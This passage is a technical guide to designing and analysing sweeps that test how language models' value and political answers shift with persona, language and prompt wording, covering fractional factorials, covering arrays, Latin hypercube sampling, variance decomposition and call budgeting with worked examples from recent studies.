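- At resolution IV, main effects are free of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliases of each other.
- At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions are aliases only of interactions among three or more factors.

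*Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) describes resolution V as suitable when effects involve at most two factors at a time. With five factors, the rule E = ABCD gives I = ABCDE and a resolution V design with 16 of the 32 cells. With seven factors, resolution III needs only 8 of the 128 cells and resolution IV needs 16, but resolution V needs 64. The Political Compass study in the previous section found that persona and language can interact strongly for Qwen-2.5, so resolution III is risky when a sweep varies both.

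*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a 16-cell fractional factorial design to test five changes to how developers build small language models, and ran each cell with two random seeds. The largest gains mostly combined, and some smaller interactions appeared with both seeds. The paper lists aliasing as an important limit of its design.

A fraction doesn't make a sweep more precise if the number of calls stays the same. With 800 calls, the full design in the example has 100 answers per cell and the half fraction has 200, but both compare 400 answers with 400. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) gives this equality as the classical result, but adds that the fraction can be somewhat more precise when the aliased effects differ from one experimental unit to the next. The full design, however, lets a researcher test whether the aliased effects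 are zero. A fraction therefore saves money mainly when each new cell is expensive, for example because a person has to check a translation. If a script assembles the prompts from ready-made parts, a researcher can often spread the same calls over all the cells and avoid aliasing.

Neat fractions are harder to construct when factors have different numbers of levels. A computer can then select a D-optimal set of cells, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the chosen effects. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used this method to plan 242 cells for a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Two effects can partly overlap in such a design, but no correlation between a two-factor and a three-factor interaction was above 0.30. Rate limits on model calls then reduced the sweep to 167 cells. These still allowed estimates of all 22 main effects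 and 28 two-factor interactions, but one factor lost one of its four levels. A researcher who has to stop a fractional sweep early should check the aliasing again, because the completed cells form a different design.

### Covering arrays

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether any combination makes the model do something unacceptable. Software testers use covering arrays for a similar problem, finding settings that crash a program. In a covering array of strength 2, every pair of levels from different factors appears in at least one cell. In an array of strength 3, every triple of levels from different factors does.

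*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. These make 36 combinations, two of which are impossible. Nine of the remaining 34 are enough to cover every possible pair. Fewer than nine would not be enough, because the operating systems and browsers alone form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs and each cell contains only one of them. In general, an array of strength *t* needs at least as many cells as the product of the *t* largest numbers of levels, provided all combinations of those levels are possible.

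According to NIST, the size of an array grows in proportion to *vᵗ* log *n* for *n* factors with *v* levels each. Adding levels therefore increases the number of tests much faster than adding factors does. A company that wants to cover pairs can include many minor layout factors more easily than a long list of languages.

If a system passes every test in an array of strength *t*, any remaining fault must involve more than *t* factors, as *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) explains. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies of fault reports, which found that testing pairs of factors could detect over 70% of software faults and testing triples about 90%. These figures come from ordinary software, and we have no good reason to assume they also hold for shifts in a language model's values.

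The half fraction in the honesty example is a covering array of strength 2. Any such array must include a cell with both the sales agent and Spanish, so the company would see the score of 0.6. In the half fraction, that cell also has option order switched on, so the array alone doesn't show which of the three factors are responsible.

Covering arrays are poor at measuring effects because they lack balance. Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, contrasts them with orthogonal arrays, in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears equally often. In a covering array, each combination must appear at least once, but some may appear more often than others. If Spanish appears mostly with the sales agent persona, the average score for Spanish will include part of that persona's effect. A covering array may also have too few cells to estimate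 every main effect. *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), from the statistics software maker JMP, compares two designs for seven two-level factors: a resolution III fraction with eight cells and a covering array with six. The overall average and seven main effects make eight unknowns, which six scores can't determine.

The guarantee also assumes that a test gives the same result every time. JMP describes replicates as wasteful for that reason, but sweeps of language models need them. If a model shows the unwanted behaviour with probability *q* in some cell, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

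1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.3, a single answer misses the behaviour 70% of the time, and the company needs nine answers to have a 96% chance of seeing it. In the honesty example a single bad answer would prove little anyway, because the model gives them 20% of the time in every other context. The company has to define a failure as an average above some threshold, such as 0.5, and collect enough answers in each cell to estimate that average. (A later section deals with the number of repeats.)

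Finding the cause requires testing more cells. Starting from the cell with everything on, the company can switch off one factor at a time. The score falls to 0.2 when either the sales agent or Spanish is removed, but stays at 0.6 with the normal option order, so persona and language are responsible. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* warns that nondeterministic systems don't support this step-by-step follow-up. With a language model, each step needs enough replicates to tell 0.2 from 0.6 reliably.

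### Latin hypercube sampling

When a sweep has thousands of possible cells and the aim is an average over all of them, the researcher can draw a sample. A purely random sample may contain too many cells in one language and too few in another. A Latin hypercube sample prevents this. Suppose the company has two personas, three languages and four answer formats, which make 24 cells, and can afford 12:

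1. For each factor, write a column with 12 entries in which every level appears equally often. The persona column has each persona six times, the language column each language four times, and the format column each format three times.
2. Shuffle each column separately.
3. Put the columns side by side and read each row as one cell.

For a numerical factor such as temperature, the researcher divides the range into 12 equal intervals and draws one value from each.

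Every level now has its fair share of cells, but the shuffling leaves the combinations to chance. Spanish is in four of the 12 cells and free text is in three. The probability that they never appear together is C(9,4) / C(12,4) = 126/495, or about 25%. On average, about three of the 12 language-format pairs will be missing. A covering array could include all 12 pairs in the same number of cells.

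### A sweep with 134,400 possible cells

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, used Latin hypercube sampling to study political answers on the Political Compass Test. They tested four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four Qwen 3 models with 4 to 32 billion. Each model ran at three levels of numerical precision, since many users store a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. Each also answered under six conditions: no persona, a centrist persona, and a persona for each corner of the compass. These choices make 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 blocks, and within a block eight factors varied:

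| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory context, such as a disclaimer about the test | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Answer keys, such as capital letters or numbers | 4 |
| Order of options and keys | 4 |
| Short or detailed persona | 2 |
| Wording of the persona | 5 |

A condition with a persona has 134,400 possible combinations, or cells. Debevc and colleagues drew 300 cells per block, about 0.2% of the total, and asked the model about all 62 propositions in each cell. That came to 18,600 questions per block and almost 2.7 million overall. They read the probability of each of the four options directly from the model before it wrote anything, so they did not need replicates. The experiment took about 40 hours of GPU time.

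The factor for the order of options and keys controls for models that choose answers by position. Its four levels are the original order, reversed labels, reversed keys, and both reversed. A model that always chooses the first option, "strongly disagree", would score (0.0, +4.36) in the original order, which looks clearly authoritarian, but (0, 0) when averaged over all four levels.

A position near the centre may therefore mean that the model's answers did not depend on the propositions. Debevc and colleagues checked this by counting how many of a model's most probable answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, where earlier studies had placed most models. Gemma 3 1B scored 50% on both axes, as random answers would, so its central position is not evidence of moderate views. The 27-billion-parameter version scored about 70%. Without a persona, the larger models mostly landed in the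 libertarian-left quarter of the compass.

Some contextual factors moved the scores much more than others. In the table, negative numbers mean a shift to the left or towards the libertarian side, on axes that run from −10 to +10.

| Change | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Often 0.5 to 0.8 in either direction | Often 0.5 to 0.8 in either direction |
| Free-text answer before choosing an option | −0.65 | −0.72 |
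| Free-text answer with explicit reasoning | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 only | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Instruction to accept each statement's premise, in free-text mode | −0.01 to +0.81 | +0.59 to +3.12 |

Language was among the most influential nuisance factors, though it rarely changed the relative positions of the personas. Instruction wording, answer keys, option order and persona wording also had noticeable effects. Placing the options before the question mattered less than language, and a disclaimer that identified the test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. Numerical precision had the smallest effect in the larger models. Nearly all of these effects were statistically significant, but with 5,400 cells per model even a trivial effect would be, so Debevc and colleagues rely on effect sizes instead. They also divide the variance among the factors, which the next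 section explains.

Personas moved the scores far more than any nuisance factor. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a persona, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The authoritarian-left persona was only partly effective. With the smallest model excluded, it moved 74% of economic answers to the left but only 48% of social answers in the authoritarian direction. Outright refusals were too rare to explain the lower social figure.

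In the larger models, lowering the temperature made the choice of option less random but more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. The results of a sweep at temperature zero may therefore look precise in each cell but still depend heavily on which cells the sweep includes.

Debevc and colleagues then tested whether the personas also affected practical tasks. In hate-speech detection, persona and ideology accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability of the "hate" label. In a small test of sentiment towards 30 debate topics, ideological personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3. A large shift on a questionnaire therefore does not reliably predict a large shift on a task.

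The multiple-choice and free-text experiments sampled their cells separately, so only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. Using the same sampled rows in both would have given far more pairs. The Qwen comparison had many more matches, but the runs with reasoning also used different temperature and length settings. The effect of reasoning is therefore aliased with the effect of those settings, just as option order is aliased with the interaction in the half fraction.

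The sample of 300 cells is large enough to estimate averages but too small to examine every combination. Covering every pair of levels takes at least 14 × 6 = 84 cells, because 14 languages and six contexts form 84 pairs. A covering array might include every pair within 300 cells, but a Latin hypercube doesn't guarantee it. Each language appears about 21 times per block and each instruction wording appears in a fifth of the cells, so the probability that a given language never appears with a given wording is about 0.8²¹, or 0.9%. With 70 such pairs, many blocks probably lack at least one. Covering every triple takes at least 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells, which is more than the sample contains. Debevc and colleagues accept this limit and recommend follow-up experiments on the largest interactions.

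The way they divided the factors is still a good template for value sweeps. They ran every persona condition, because personas were a target, and sampled the nuisance factors within each condition. The company could do the same by crossing its personas with its real system prompts and drawing a new sample of layouts and paraphrases for each combination.

### What a reduced set of tests leaves undetected

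To check how much a small design misses, we need results from every cell. Wan and Wang (2026) collected these in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about images. They changed the images in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave each question 20 changed images, 20 changed texts and 400 combinations of the two. With 1,500 questions and four models, they collected 2.6 million answers.

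In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred or only the text contained small character errors, but answered "brown" when both changes were made together. Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, 28.7% failed in at least one combination, although only 0.5% of the combined tests failed. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 25.8% and 0.4%. Chance explains few of these failures, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, while fewer than 1% of matched passing tests failed when rerun.

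The shortcut of testing the 25 combinations in which both changes are at full strength misses some failures. Of the questions that also passed these tests, 14.1% failed on other combinations for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. The worst combination for a question was often just below full strength, partly because each strength had its own random typing errors.

Pairwise covering arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than this shortcut. With 25 tests per question, they found 53% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL, while starting with the strongest changes found 65% and 68%. Random choice found about 43% for both. An order based on the failures of other models found about 80%, which suggests that results from earlier models are worth keeping.

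Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image change and of the text change as four separate factors. Their covering arrays included every pair of levels, as guaranteed, but many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors. If they had instead defined two factors, the complete image variant and the complete text variant, covering every pair would have required all 400 combinations. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how the researcher divides the context into factors.

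The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and a wrong colour is easier to recognise than a change in values, so the exact percentages may not carry over to value questions. The results are still a reason not to approve a model because it passed tests of one change at a time, and another reason to look at items separately.

### Matching the design to the aim

The table uses seven two-level factors as the example for each design. Adding levels increases the number of cells in every design except the Latin hypercube, whose size the researcher chooses.

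| Aim | Design | Cells out of 128 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen single changes around one baseline | One at a time | 8 | Misses effects that need two changes together |
| Measure all effects of a few target factors | Full factorial | 128 | Grows too fast for many factors |
| Rank factors when interactions are probably small | Resolution III fraction | 8 | An interaction can look like a main effect |
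| Measure main effects when pairs may interact | Resolution IV fraction | 16 | Can't always tell which pair interacts |
| Measure main effects and pairwise interactions | Fraction of resolution V or higher | 64 | Assumes that higher interactions are small |
| Check every pair of levels for failures | Covering array of strength 2 | 6 | Can't measure effects, and needs replicates when answers vary |
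| Estimate the average and spread over many nuisance factors | Latin hypercube sample | Any number | Leaves combinations to chance |

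## How much of the variation comes from persona, language, wording and chance?

A sweep produces thousands of scores. Some differ because the persona or language changed, and others because the model gave a different answer to the same prompt. Analysis of variance divides the total variation among these sources.

### Separating chance from context

Take a single item. As before, f(c) is the average score over endless repetitions in context *c*, and M is the average of f(c) over all contexts. The distance of any score *y* from M has two parts:

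y − M = (f(c) − M) + (y − f(c))

Squaring both sides and averaging over all contexts and answers gives the variance of *y* on the left. On the right, the product of the two parts averages to zero, because the deviations from f(c) cancel out within each context. This leaves the law of total variance:

Var(y) = Var(f(c)) + average of Var(y | c)

The term Var(f(c)) is the variance between contexts, and the last term is the chance variance among answers to the same prompt.

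In the company's example, factor A is the sales agent persona, B is Spanish and C is the reversed option order. The model puts the sale ahead of honesty 60% of the time when it plays the sales agent in Spanish, and 20% of the time in all other contexts. An answer scores 1 if it puts the sale first and 0 otherwise. If all statements behave alike and each level is equally common, M is 0.3 and the variance between contexts is ¾ × (0.2 − 0.3)² + ¼ × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.03.

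A yes/no answer with average *p* has variance p(1 − p). This variance is 0.16 in three quarters of the contexts and 0.24 in the rest, so it averages 0.18. Adding the variance of 0.03 between contexts gives a total of 0.21, which matches 0.3 × 0.7.

Context therefore accounts for only 14% of the variance between single answers, although one combination triples the rate of bad answers. If the company averages 100 answers in each cell, the variance due to chance falls to 0.0018 and the share due to context rises to 94%. A variance share is hard to interpret unless the researcher states whether it refers to single answers or to averages.

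### Dividing the context part among factors

We can split the variance between contexts further. For factor A, we average f at each level and subtract M. The averages are 0.2 with the nurse and 0.4 with the sales agent, so the deviations are −0.1 and +0.1, and their variance is 0.01. The variance for factor B is also 0.01. Both levels of C average 0.3, so C contributes nothing.

The interaction is whatever the main effects leave over:

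g(a, b) = f(a, b) − M − g(a) − g(b)

Here g(a) and g(b) are the deviations for the two factors. The interaction term is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.1 with both factors on, +0.1 with both off, and −0.1 with only one on, so its variance is also 0.01. The three variances add up to 0.03, so A, B and their interaction each account for a third of the variance between contexts.

The variance components add up to the total variance only when the factors vary independently. In an unbalanced design, such as a covering array, some of the variance is shared between factors, and its split depends on which factor the analysis counts first.

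Sobol indices express the same split in two ways. The first-order index of a factor is its main-effect share, which is 1/3 for A. The total index adds every interaction that involves the factor, which gives 2/3 for both A and B. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every factor in it.

The total index is a better guide than the first-order index to whether a factor can be dropped. Suppose a model gets the same high honesty score as a nurse in English and as a sales agent in Spanish, and the same low score in the other two combinations. Persona and language then both have first-order indices of zero, even though together they determine the score. Only a total index near zero shows that a factor makes little difference anywhere in the design.

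### Why the shares depend on the chosen levels

Now suppose the sales agent appears in only one context in five, while half of the conversations are still in Spanish. The model's behaviour in every cell stays the same, but the shares change:

| Contexts with the sales agent | Persona (A) | Language (B) | Interaction (AB) | Variance between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0.0144 |
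| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.0300 |
| 80% | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0.0384 |

Language matters only when the model plays the sales agent, so it accounts for a larger share of the variation as that persona becomes more common. If a share *p* of contexts use the sales persona and a share *q* use the language that changes the answer, then persona alone accounts for q(1 − p)/(1 − pq) of the variation, language alone for p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), and their interaction for (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

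Variance shares depend on both the model and the levels chosen for each factor. A company that wants to know what drives variation among its customers should weight the levels by how often they occur there. Someone comparing two models should use the same levels and weights for both, and should report the variances as well as the shares, since a factor's share can fall when only another factor's variance has risen.

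### Subtracting the noise

The calculation so far used true averages, which nobody has. The usual measure of a share, eta-squared, comes straight from the observed scores:

η² = SS(effect) / SS(total)

SS(total) is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the overall average. For a main effect, SS(effect) is the same sum with each score replaced by the average for its level.

Chance inflates SS(effect). If the company collects five answers in each of its eight cells, it has 40 answers, each with a chance variance of 0.18. On average, this adds 0.18/40 = 0.0045 to the apparent variance of every effect. Three factors have seven effects (three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction), so chance adds 0.0315 in total, more than the true context variance of 0.03. Option order would account for about 7% of the apparent context variance even though it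 has no effect.

Replicates make it possible to remove this excess. Let *s²* be the average variance among repeated answers in the same cell. The corrected sum of squares is

SS(effect) − df × s²

where df is the number of levels minus one for a main effect, and the product of those numbers for an interaction. In the example, this subtracts 0.18 from each sum of squares, or 0.0045 from each variance.

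The correction is right only on average, so the variance estimate for a small effect can be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets negative estimates to zero, as is common. It has only one score per cell, so it can't separate the highest-order interaction from chance.

Without replicates, even a frontier model's sensitivity to wording is uncertain. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard benchmark questions with typos, padding and paraphrases. They used the law of total variance to split the variation in right and wrong answers into variance between questions and variance among versions of the same question. Differences among versions accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered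 each version only once, so Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds that may include chance variation.

A value sweep has to account for differences between its items. A model agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, and this variance can be much larger than all the rest without indicating inconsistency. However, if a change of context shifts the model's answers to some items more than others, that interaction is part of the effect of context.

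### When the levels are a sample

Eta-squared describes only the levels that the researcher tested. When those levels are a sample, as with paraphrases, a random-effects model estimates the variance over the whole pool, called a variance component:

σ²(wording) = variance of the wording averages − s²/n

where *n* is the number of answers per wording. Suppose ten paraphrases of one statement receive 20 answers each, their averages have a variance of 0.05, and repeated answers to the same paraphrase have a variance of 0.40. The wording component is 0.05 − 0.40/20 = 0.03. For a single answer to a randomly drawn paraphrase, wording accounts for 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.40), or 7% of the variance.

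*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) fits a larger model of this kind. It treats items and prompt variants as sampled and model and temperature as fixed, and it gives each interaction that involves a sampled factor its own variance component. These interactions matter because a prompt can raise one model's score and lower another's, so *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) bases its claim that prompts matter little on both the prompt's main effect and its interactions with the model.

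Measuring the effect of wording requires testing several wordings, because repeating one prompt doesn't capture it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a grader whose scores change with the phrasing of a prompt but not when the same prompt is repeated. Repeated grading gives a perfect reliability of 1.000, while comparing three phrasings reveals the variance between them, though imprecisely.

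A factor with few levels always gives an imprecise estimate of its variance component. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well differences between five models would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model). The coefficient was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which covers most of that scale.

### Yes/no answers and rating scales

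The chance variance of a yes/no answer depends on the probability p of a yes, so it changes whenever a context changes p. Many researchers therefore analyse the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), with logistic regression, where the chance variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey of people in which the standard deviation was 0.55 between participants and 1.25 between scenarios. Squaring these figures and adding 3.29 gives the total variance, of which about 6% comes from participants, 30% from scenarios and 64% from chance.

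The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose a model endorses a statement 50% of the time, either of two factors alone raises this to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. Each factor multiplies the odds by about four, so there is no interaction in log-odds. There is one in percentage points, because the second factor adds 14 points when the first is present and 30 when it is absent. A company that cares about the number of bad answers should look at the percentages.

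Cramér's V measures how strongly a factor is associated with a categorical answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used it to compare changes to a stock-trading scenario in which models could break a rule, with 300 answers per cell. Changing incidental names, such as the company whose shares were traded, gave values of 0.11 to 0.16, while changes to wording and sentence structure all gave values above 0.53. Larger edits tended to have larger effects, so part of this difference may come from the size of the edit rather than its type.

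Rating scales raise another problem. Treating ratings as numbers assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 3 to 4. Averages also hide changes in the distribution. If a model always answers 3 in one context, and splits evenly between 1 and 5 in another, its average is 3 in both. The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

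W(P, Q) = Σ |P(answer ≤ k) − Q(answer ≤ k)|

The sum runs over the scale points *k*. In this case the distance is 2, since every answer has to move two steps.

### A study in which context explains about 90%

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured how far system prompts can move a model's political answers. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, with a no-persona baseline and 12 personas. The personas pushed towards the economic left, the economic right, libertarian views or authoritarian views, with three intensities for each direction. A typical persona was at least a paragraph long and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

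Every model answered 70 political statements ten times in each context at a temperature of 0.7. That makes 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers. Bućan and colleagues converted the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes and divided the variance as follows on the two main ones:

| Source | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction of context and model | 8.4% | 5.1% |
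| Remainder | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The remainder is small partly because each axis score combines many answers, which averages out most of the chance variation. The remainder also includes no variation from wording or language, because the study held both fixed.

The interaction is three to seven times as large as the main effect of the model, so the models differ more in how they respond to a persona than in their average positions. Across the 12 personas, Kimi K2 moved an average of 33.3 points from its baseline and DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 moved 24.0. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank the models exactly, but Bućan and colleagues distinguish a group of three that moved about 20% further than the other four.

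Even so, the models mostly shifted on the same statements. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, the average rank correlation between two models' shifts across the 70 statements was 0.79. The average was lower for moderate personas, ranging from 0.34 to 0.46 across the four directions.

The length of the political personas did not cause their large effect on the score. For DeepSeek, a neutral persona as long as the strongest political ones moved the score by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the political ones.

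### Saturation and two measures of movement

A stronger persona did not always move a model further, an effect Bućan and colleagues call saturation. On the economic axis, five of the seven models gave answers that were less left-wing under the radical left persona than under the intermediate one. When movement on both axes is combined, three of the seven moved less under the radical left persona.

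They argue that if a model simply mirrored its instructions, its answers would keep shifting as the instructions became more extreme. Trained limits on extreme answers could explain the pattern, but so could a questionnaire with little room left at the end of its scale or a flaw in the radical prompt, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. The most extreme level may not produce the largest shift, so a sweep that tests only "none" and "radical" can underestimate a model's range.

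The direction in which models appear easier to steer depends on the measure. Displacement is the distance a model moves from its baseline, and proximity is the distance that remains to the target:

| Strongest persona | Displacement | Distance left to target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

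The models follow right-wing instructions more readily than left-wing ones if judged by how far they move, but less readily if judged by how close they get to the target. Both results follow from the starting point, because six of the seven models began on the economic left and had further to move to reach the right-wing target. On the society axis, the authoritarian persona produces the larger shift and also gets the models closer to its target, so the starting point doesn't make the two measures disagree in every case.

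Displacement also depends on how often a model is initially neutral, because a mostly neutral model has more answers to change. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose the neutral option 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite only 6.4%.

### Why another audit credits the model with over 90%

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They gave seven models three political questionnaires with ten different openings, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". Model identity explained over 90% of the variance on each of the five axes in their main results, and 98.1% on one of them. The opening explained between 0.4% and 1.7%. (A fuller breakdown includes one axis on which the model's share is only 73%.)

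Bućan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the designs of the two studies. They varied the persona and held the wording fixed, while Sakhawat and colleagues did the reverse. The results are compatible because, in each study, a large share of the variation came from something the researchers varied widely.

The wording varied very little. Sakhawat and colleagues changed one line, left the propositions unchanged and required every answer in the same strict format. On the 20-point economic axis of the Political Compass, each model's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 across the ten openings, while the models' averages ranged from −6.3 to +3.0. Leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model on the right, would cut the variance between models by about four fifths, but differences between models would still account for about 96% of the total variance.

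Even the small spread across openings may be chance, because each model took each questionnaire only once per opening. In another part of the study, 26 models each answered an identical prompt ten times, and their economic scores had standard deviations of up to 0.9. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) directly compares the effect of changing a prompt with that of repeating it, using verdicts on everyday moral conflicts. Surface changes reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13% that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%.

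Testing a narrow set of openings can't establish that wording in general has little effect. Röttger and colleagues had used similar openings on GPT-3.5 and found that the economic score differed by 1.7 points between two of them. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also found that phrasing can significantly change scores, whereas standard generation settings hardly do. Debevc and colleagues found a similar pattern in their variance analysis.

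Bućan and colleagues concede that their context share is high partly because they chose personas to cover the political range. They argue that the low model share is a real finding, since it would have been larger if models had resisted the personas. This is only partly convincing, because each share is a fraction of the same total variance. If the personas had moved every model one tenth as far, with the average differences between models and the remainder unchanged, the context and interaction variances on the economic axis would shrink to a hundredth of their size. The model share would then rise from 2.5% to about 56%. The results are solid evidence that models respond strongly to these personas, but "under 3%" is not a general estimate of how much the choice of model matters.

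### When the layout outweighs the persona

Neither audit varied personas and wording together. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, did so for 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas as the target factor and five equivalent versions of each of four nuisance factors:

- the wording of the persona;
- the task instruction;
- the wording of the questionnaire item;
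- the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5, A–E or x1–x5.

A full factorial of these factors has 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 prompts per item. Schwager and colleagues ran it for the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and repeated the test with the Short Dark Triad, which measures traits such as narcissism. Like Debevc and colleagues, they read answer probabilities directly instead of sampling each prompt repeatedly.

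To divide up the variation, they calculated the Wasserstein distance *d* between the answer distributions of every pair of prompts. The total variation over N prompts is

SS(total) = (1/N) × Σ d²

with each pair counted once. For ordinary numbers this equals the usual sum of squares around the average. Applying the same formula separately within each level of a factor, and adding up the results, gives the variation that the factor leaves unexplained. The rest, divided by SS(total), is the factor's share R². The artefact share then compares the nuisance factors with the persona:

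artefact share = ΣR²(nuisance) / (ΣR²(nuisance) + R²(persona))

If the persona explains 15% of the variation and the four nuisance factors together explain 25%, the artefact share is 25/40, or about 63%. This ratio leaves out the other 60% of the variation. With no chance variation in the data, that 60% must come from interactions, which Schwager and colleagues describe as large but did not break down further.

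On the Big Five questionnaire, the average distance between answers to two equivalent prompts was 0.5 to 1.05 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. Changing the task instructions or option symbols usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. The artefact share was above 50% for most models and most items. Larger models responded more to the persona, but some items stayed above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

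A small effect can also mean that the model ignored part of the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to changes in some prompt components, but the persona had almost no influence on it either, and option symbols drove most of its answers. Low sensitivity to wording is therefore a good sign only when the model still responds to the target factor.

The choice of personas again affects the shares. Schwager and colleagues used descriptions of ordinary people, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga, and acknowledge that these may contain too little information about the traits in question. Extreme personas like those of Bućan and colleagues would probably have produced a lower artefact share. The models are far smaller than current frontier models, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. But the design works for any model if researchers use repeated answers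 instead of probabilities.

### Comparing the noise with differences between models

A common use of value scores is to rank models or place them on a map of cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether the differences between models are large enough to support this. They gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys and calculated three standard deviations for each question:

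- σ(seed), across ten repeated answers to one prompt;
- σ(prompt), across 30 system prompts that combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent;
- σ(culture), across the average answers of the models.

They then defined a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

Three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Among the other 117, the median ratio was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56, and 49 pairs (42%) had a ratio above 1. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini's was above 1 on two. The question on abortion had the highest median ratio, 1.38. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the cultural map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

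The ratio adds standard deviations, but independent sources of noise combine by adding their variances. If σ(seed) and σ(prompt) are both 0.6 and σ(culture) is 1, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined noise has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.36) ≈ 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound, so some of the 49 pairs might pass a standard variance comparison. The ratio could also understate the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a σ(seed) of zero on every question because the study ran it deterministically, so that zero doesn't measure its variation in normal use.

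A question's median ratio can be low even when one of the models is unstable. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the median was 0.57, partly because four models always gave the highest rating, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other system prompts. The ratio also depends on which models are in the panel. Adding a model with unusual answers would raise σ(culture) and lower the ratio for all the others without making their answers any steadier.

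## How should a fixed number of model calls be divided?

A company that can make 6,000 model calls has to decide how many contexts to test, how many items to ask in each, and how many times to repeat each item. Repeats are the easiest to add because they need no new text, but they are the least useful for most purposes.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose the company draws C contexts and I items at random, asks every item in every context, and repeats each question R times. The average of all the answers then has the variance

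Var(average) = σ²(context)/C + σ²(item)/I + σ²(interaction)/(C × I) + σ²(noise)/(C × I × R)

The four σ² are variance components, as in the previous section. The square root of the total is the standard error of the average.

- The context term reflects the luck of the draw: the chosen contexts may bring out more or less honesty than the pool they came from. Only more contexts reduce it.
- The item term does the same for items, and only more items reduce it.
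- The interaction term arises because a context can shift some items more than others. Every new pair of context and item reduces it.
- Every call reduces the noise term, whether or not the call is a repeat.

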